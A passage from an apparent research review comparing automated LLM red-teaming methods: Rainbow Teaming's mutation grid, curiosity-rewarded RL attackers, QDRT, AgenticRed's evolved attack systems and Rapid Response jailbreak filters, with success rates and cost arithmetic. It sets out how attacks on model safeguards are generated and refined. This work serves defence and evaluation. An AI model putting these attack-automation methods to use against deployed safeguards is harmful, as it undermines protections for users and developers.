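A team should also hold out later versions of the target, training the attacker on results from before an update and testing it on the updated model. The *SEAS* results show how much a random split would miss. If a team had randomly split the original attacker's attempts against the original target, both halves would have shown a success rate of about 55%. That attacker's success rate fell to 16% after the target was retrained once, and to 3% after two more rounds. A team would want to replay old prompts on the new version to measure how many no longer work, and also have the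 attacker write new prompts to measure whether its training is still useful.

Defences need equally demanding tests. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence trained on two or three attack methods from a pool of five. Among unseen attacks, it worked best on those related to the training attacks, so a test on unseen attacks can still be fairly easy.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and tested it on several kinds of attack held out of training. The researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Labelling errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the 11% that still counted as successes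 in that case.

Other tests gave much lower failure rates. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. After a person corrected one wrong verdict, none of the human competitors' original attacks counted as successful. On one difficult family of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The stronger half was so much harder partly because it had been picked for its success against an earlier defender.

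All of these results come from the developer. GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks used in the tests, so a weakness it never learned to exploit could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing. It was trained less on attacks with images, on longer conversations and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. The paper is therefore good evidence that the loop improves resistance to prompt injection, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks. The competition-style test left out the protections around OpenAI's products, so real attackers may succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

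### Turning a few jailbreaks into a filter

Retraining a large model takes time. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a faster repair, in which a developer notices a new jailbreak and quickly updates a filter to block others like it. The method has three steps:

1. Collect one or a few successful prompts for each attack strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise each strategy and write about 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful goals.
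3. Fine-tune the filter on the generated prompts, the original ones and ordinary user requests.

The second step is much like using an attacker model to produce variants of family A, except that the variants train the defence.

The researchers tried this with six attack strategies on three models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o. After the filter saw one example of each strategy, the average success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. For modified versions of the strategies, such as those with a different encoding, it fell by 93.6%. The attacks used in training and testing had different goals, so the filter had learned to recognise the strategies and not just the subjects.

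The generated examples made the defence much more effective. When the developer only repeated the observed prompts, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and modified strategies. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, which blocked prompts matching certain text patterns, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the modified ones.

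After fine-tuning, the filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests. It might raise more false alarms elsewhere, because the harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat, and the filter had learned what those users' requests look like.

Each modified attack is a variant of a strategy the filter had already seen, although Peng and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-distribution". The experiment gives good reason to expect the method to generalise within a family of attacks, but no evidence that it would stop a new family. The researchers also didn't test the filter against attackers who know how it was trained and design prompts to get around it.

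Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the first successful jailbreaks. The experiment assumes that somebody can identify a harmful response after the model has sent it. The developer may have time to fix the weakness if misuse takes a long series of successful exchanges, but not if a single response could cause serious harm.

Anthropic plans to use the same approach, generating synthetic jailbreaks that resemble the ones it discovers and training a new classifier on them. To test the new classifier, a red team should generate prompts with a different language model from the one that wrote the training examples. Otherwise, the classifier may do well on the test by recognising that model's writing style, but fail when a person uses the same strategy in their own words.

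## How learning from the record compares with open-ended search

Every fix to a target model makes part of the attack record outdated, so a red team also needs a way to find failures missing from its old results. Open-ended search does this by varying recent successes, without training a model on the results.

The main example is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which applied quality-diversity search to jailbreaks, looking for a strong example of every kind of attack at once.

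### Filling a grid with attacks

The researchers listed ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as slang or role play. Each of the 100 combinations is a cell in a grid, and each cell holds one prompt. A language model fills the grid with first attempts, and the search then repeats five steps:

1. **Pick a parent.** A program takes one prompt from the grid at random.
2. **Pick a destination.** The program chooses another cell, strongly favouring those whose current prompt scores badly. With the paper's settings, a cell that scores 0.2 comes up about 1,100 times as often as one that scores 0.9.
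3. **Mutate.** The attacker model rewrites the parent for the new risk category and then for the new style. The program discards the result if it shares too much wording with the parent.
4. **Judge.** The target responds. A language-model judge compares this response with the one that the destination's current prompt drew, and decides which is more harmful. It does so several times, swapping the order, and the majority wins.
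5. **Replace.** If the new prompt wins, it takes over the cell.

The loop adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. Samvelyan and colleagues expected it to suit jailbreaks because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

Rainbow Teaming's grid is also an attack record, though a very small one. It keeps the current winning prompt in each cell, with its response and score, but discards all failures and earlier winners. Zhou and colleagues accordingly list Rainbow Teaming as having no attack memory. A team couldn't train a success predictor on the grid alone, since a predictor also needs failures to learn from. The grid only provides text for the attacker model to start from.

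After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the prompts the search kept, so they aren't comparable with per-attempt rates. Each round handled 16 or 32 candidates, so a run went through 32,000 to 64,000 candidates and ended with about 92 working prompts against the Llama models, or roughly one for every 350 to 700 candidates. The search found working prompts more often than that, but it replaced many of them with stronger ones.

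### What the starting points add

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the old prompts helped by comparing their full method with two other versions. One ignored the grid and wrote every candidate from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. The full method had a higher success rate than both, so reusing prompts and moving them between categories both helped the search.

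The researchers published exact figures for a harmless version of the test, a search for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when starting from scratch. It also raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.91. Fine-tuning on successes usually reduces variety somewhat, but here the questions became more varied, with Self-BLEU falling from 0.60 to 0.50.

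That benefit depends on the filter in step 3. Without it, 99% of the prompts in the jailbreak grid worked, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A fictional scenario can also contain slang or an appeal to authority, so one effective prompt can fit many cells with small changes, and the search fills the grid with near-copies. Even a method designed for variety can therefore suffer diversity collapse, as FLIRT did.

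Starting from previously found attacks also works outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

Search can also reveal failures that remain after a repair. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. Their success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the repaired model still ended with working prompts in 39% of the cells. The 39% came after thousands of tries, unlike the 0.3%, but as in the *SEAS* experiment, a fixed set of prompts made the target look safer than it was.

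### Rewarding novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* does without a grid and builds the search for new prompts into reinforcement learning. For a prompt x that draws the response y, the attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β log(p(x) / p_start(x)) − λ_E log p(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ Bᵢ(x)

The first term is the judge's score for the response, and the second is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third, an entropy bonus, rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. The last adds two novelty scores, one based on Self-BLEU and one on embeddings. Both fall as the prompt becomes more similar to prompts the attacker has already generated during training.

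The entropy bonus alone isn't enough, because an attacker that chooses evenly among 50 known prompts is hard to predict but finds nothing new. Novelty scores fall with repetition, so a prompt earns less reward each time the attacker reuses it, even if it keeps working.

Suppose 90 of an attacker's first 100 prompts come from family A and 10 from family B. Family A always works and family B works half the time. The similarity between two prompts is 0.9 within a family and 0.2 across families, and the attacker loses the average similarity to its earlier prompts (an average keeps the arithmetic simple):

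| Next prompt | Average success | Average similarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Family B | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The attacker now gets a higher reward for prompts from family B, even though they succeed less often. This advantage shrinks as the attacker writes more of them, and the rewards for the two families are equal when about 86% of all prompts come from family A.

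The first tests used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, as the target. The curious attacker drew about as many toxic responses as one trained without the extra terms, and its prompts were much more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, such as Dolly 7B, it drew more toxic responses and used more varied prompts. The researchers also tested an older idea, rewarding the attacker for drawing varied responses. This did much less to vary the prompts, because repeating the same prompts can still draw varied responses.

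All these targets were easy to provoke, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between rewards is more useful, since each attacker started from the same model and attacked the same target. Training and open-ended search also overlap in this method, which updates the attacker's parameters but uses its old prompts as a list of prompts to avoid repeating.

### Adding memory, scoring and training to the grid

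Later methods kept Rainbow Teaming's grid and changed how the search uses it. Ruby Teaming adds a memory as a third dimension to record more of the search's successful attacks. Ferret, a different method from the FERRET framework of 2026, adds a scoring step to choose among several new candidates.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts Ferret to multi-turn conversations, with a set of prompts in each of 100 cells. Testing several candidates makes a success in each round more likely but uses more queries. The target responds to every candidate before the program scores it, so scoring saves queries only if the better prompts it selects lead to more successes later.

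*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* goes further and trains attackers on what the grid holds. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. The method, QDRT, first fine-tunes a small model on an existing set of attacks, labelling each one with its cell. It then trains four copies by reinforcement learning. A program gives an attacker a cell to aim for, and the reward for its prompt is

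reward = P(right risk category) × P(right attack style) × P(unsafe response)

Judges estimate the three factors. A prompt that works but belongs in another cell scores very low, so an attacker can't score well by writing family A prompts for every request.

Each cell stores many prompts instead of one. When a cell is full, a more toxic prompt replaces the least toxic one. The grid now supplies about half of the training examples. Every 400 steps, a program reassigns the attack styles, giving each attacker the ones it already tends to write.

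The same paper contains the closest published comparison of training and grid search. The main figure below is the QD-score, which adds up the judge's probability of an unsafe response for the best prompt in each cell, so the maximum is 154. Coverage is in brackets:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training record itself | 29.6 (37%) | 34.8 (32%) | 51.3 (35%) |
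| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.2 (58%) | 31.7 (57%) | 65.1 (61%) |
| Fine-tuning with cell labels and a loss that preserves variety | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| Reinforcement learning without a variety reward | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
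| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

Ruby Teaming had higher averages than Rainbow Teaming on all three targets, which suggests that the memory helps. The gain on Qwen is doubtful, because Ruby Teaming's score there varied by 32 points between runs.

Ordinary fine-tuning beat Rainbow Teaming on two targets but clearly lost to it on Gemma. Fine-tuning with cell labels and the variety-preserving loss beat Rainbow Teaming on all three, but scored lower than Ruby Teaming on Gemma. These results favour training, but the trained attackers had a better start because their record came from running PAIR, the method that repeatedly revises a prompt, on the raw data. Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from the raw data, and the paper doesn't say that their budgets matched those of the trained attackers.

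Comparisons among the lower rows are fairer because the three reinforcement-learning methods used the same number of evaluations and training steps, with five runs each. QDRT scored highest on every target. On Llama, the average score of a filled cell was 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNet, so QDRT's lead there came from filling more cells. Coverage includes cells whose best prompt is weak, so 98% coverage does not mean a 98% success rate.

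Rainbow Teaming fills the whole grid in its own paper, but only 40–66% of the grid in the tests in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. This is partly because the two papers label prompts differently. Rainbow Teaming labels a prompt with the style that the attacker model aimed for, without checking the result, whereas *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* has a judge assign the style. Different grids, models and budgets may account for the rest of the gap.

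In tests on smaller targets, storing prompts by cell gave better results than only training several attackers, and rewarding the right cell improved the results further. More attackers also helped. On Gemma, the score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

### Searching over designs of red-teaming systems

Rainbow Teaming uses a fixed procedure to search for prompts, while *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) searches for the procedure itself. Its archive has no grid and stores complete red-teaming systems, written as code, with each system's success rate.

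In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems. A program tests them on a small set of goals, runs the best one on a larger set and adds it to the archive. The systems also share a memory of failed prompts to avoid resending them.

The archive began with two designs, which succeeded on 4% and about 50% of goals on Llama 2 7B. Within six generations, the search produced a system that succeeded on 96%. It reached 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B.

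The search needed a good starting example and a capable model as the designer. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two designs from the starting record, the search stopped improving after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer also gave clearly worse results.

Even this search kept returning to familiar ideas. Over ten generations against Llama 2, every system used attack templates and combined or mutated prompts as a genetic algorithm does. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the published research in the training data of the model that designed the systems. In effect, that model had already learned from a record, the scientific literature, and its designs leaned towards the methods found there.

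A separate version rewards systems whose successful prompts are far from earlier successes in embedding space. The successful prompts kept spreading out over the run, though an embedding measure can count the same attack on a new subject as a new attack.

The finished systems transferred well to some commercial models without further changes. They succeeded on every goal tested against GPT-5.1 and on 88% against GPT-5.2, but on fewer than half against Claude Haiku 4.5. These are no longer the newest models. *Claudini* (2026) applies the same idea to suffix attacks, using an automated research agent to look for better versions of algorithms like GCG.

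### How fair the published comparisons are

A fair test needs the same target, judge and budget for both approaches. The comparisons so far meet these conditions only in part:

| Comparison | Target | Judge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT and other reinforcement-learning attackers | Same | Same | Same evaluations and training steps |
| Fine-tuned attackers and Rainbow or Ruby Teaming | Same | Same | Not reported as equal, and different starting data |
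| Rainbow Teaming and PAIR | Same | Same | 1,000 prompts against 2,000, with no count of queries |
| AgenticRed and earlier methods on commercial models | Same models | Unclear | Unclear, since the rivals' figures come from another paper |

Several experiments described earlier gave both methods the same budget, including those comparing learned with random combination and GPT-Red with an untrained model. They measure what learning adds, but none includes a grid search. AmpleGCG's comparison with its own search, at 257 tries per goal, comes closer, but that search looks for effective suffixes and does nothing to vary them.

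There is no good measurement of whether learning from past results or open-ended search gets more successes per query. The trained generator should do better on familiar attacks, because it has already learned patterns that a search has to rediscover. Its advantage should shrink on a target that has changed.

In attacks on recent models, reacting to the target's responses seems to matter most. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals, and three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts, while fixed disguises hardly ever worked. A trained attacker can also revise its prompts, so this result is stronger evidence against resending old prompts than against training.

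### Variety and unknown failures

Training on past successes often makes an attacker's prompts less varied, but the results for QDRT show that it doesn't have to. With equal budgets on Llama 3.1 8B, attackers trained by reinforcement learning covered 58% of the grid without a variety reward and 96% when they had to aim for particular cells. The choice of reward evidently matters more than whether the attacker's parameters change.

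Finding a failure that nobody has thought of is harder for both approaches. A grid has no cell for a new kind of attack, so a prompt that uses one goes under an existing label, where a slightly more harmful example of a known attack may replace it. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering categories automatically.

A novelty reward doesn't rely on a list of categories, but it depends on a similarity measure that may miss what is new about an attack. A fine-tuned generator rarely writes prompts far from those in its record. Search therefore has the better incentive for finding unknown failures, because it rewards prompts that are new as well as effective. No experiment described here tests this directly by counting how many previously unknown attack families each approach finds.

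A grid of 100 cells would also supply only a few variants of one attack, but testing a repair can take hundreds. Saving earlier versions of the grid could increase that number of variants about tenfold. Samvelyan and colleagues say their search is less likely to produce a prompt for one specific harmful request than methods with a single goal.

### Dependence on the judge

Even without training, a search favors prompts that suit its particular judge, because the judge decides which prompts survive. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by replacing the pairwise comparison in step 4 with a numerical score from Llama Guard. The final prompts scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4, which was not used in the search. The numerical version also stopped improving once its scores approached the maximum of 1, whereas the pairwise judge could still choose the more harmful of two successful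 responses.

Changing the judge can also change the size of a result. In the comparison with PAIR, both methods used the same attacker model, and a prompt counted as working if the judge classified any of four responses as harmful. With Llama Guard as the judge, Rainbow Teaming found 66 working prompts covering 41 goals, and PAIR found 14 covering 11. With a second classifier, the number of working prompts was only 8 for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming led under both judges, but the target looks much less vulnerable under the second.

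In a test on cybersecurity, automated judges marked every prompt in the final grids as successful, while a human expert evaluation gave a success rate of 80–94%. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 responses from AgenticRed. The reported error rates imply that the automated judge counted 151 of these as successes and that people rejected 13 of the 151. Those 13 were a quarter of all the responses that people considered failures.

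QDRT's check covers only part of the problem. When a different model relabelled the attack styles, QDRT kept its lead on all three targets. But the toxicity scores stayed the same, and they came from Llama Guard, which had also supplied the training reward. Beutel and colleagues warn that a red team that uses automated graders this way may find weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

A false success can keep its cell in a grid for the rest of the run if the judge rates the response as extremely harmful, and any prompt derived from it may repeat the error. But as with a strategy memory, someone who notices the error can delete the entry and any prompts derived from it without retraining anything.

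### When training pays for itself

Suppose a record costs 20,000 queries to build. Open-ended search needs 50 queries per success, and a generator trained on the record needs 10. For N successes, the costs are

search: 50N

training: 20,000 + 10N

Training and search use the same number of queries, 25,000 each, when the number of successes is N = 20,000 / (50 − 10) = 500. Search uses fewer queries below that number, and training uses fewer above it. If the record already exists from earlier red teaming, training saves queries from the first success.

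The answer changes if the two methods' successes aren't equally useful:

| Change to the example | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| The team already had half of the record | 250 |
| A change to the target raises the generator's cost to 40 queries | 2,000 |
| Only distinct successes count: 80% of those from search, 20% of those from the generator | 1,600 |

In the last row, a distinct success takes 62.5 queries by search and 50 with the generator. If fewer than 16% of the generator's successes were distinct, training the generator would never save queries, however long the team used it. Training also uses more queries than search if the developer fixes the weakness too early. For example, the team will have used 23,000 queries by the generator's first 300 successes, and search would have found that many with 15,000.

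Queries to the target are only part of the computation. For each candidate, Rainbow Teaming makes two calls to the attacker model, one to the target and four to the judge. A full run took about two days on a large cluster. QDRT took about 48 hours to train, compared with about 112 for the two rival reinforcement-learning methods, mainly because its attackers can train in parallel. Parallel training shortens the wait but does not necessarily reduce the total computation.

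The break-even calculation also leaves out any jailbreaks found while building the record. If the team built the record by open-ended search at 50 queries per success, those 20,000 queries would already have found 400 jailbreaks. If the team has a use for these, it can search first and train on the results, and each later success then takes 10 queries instead of 50.
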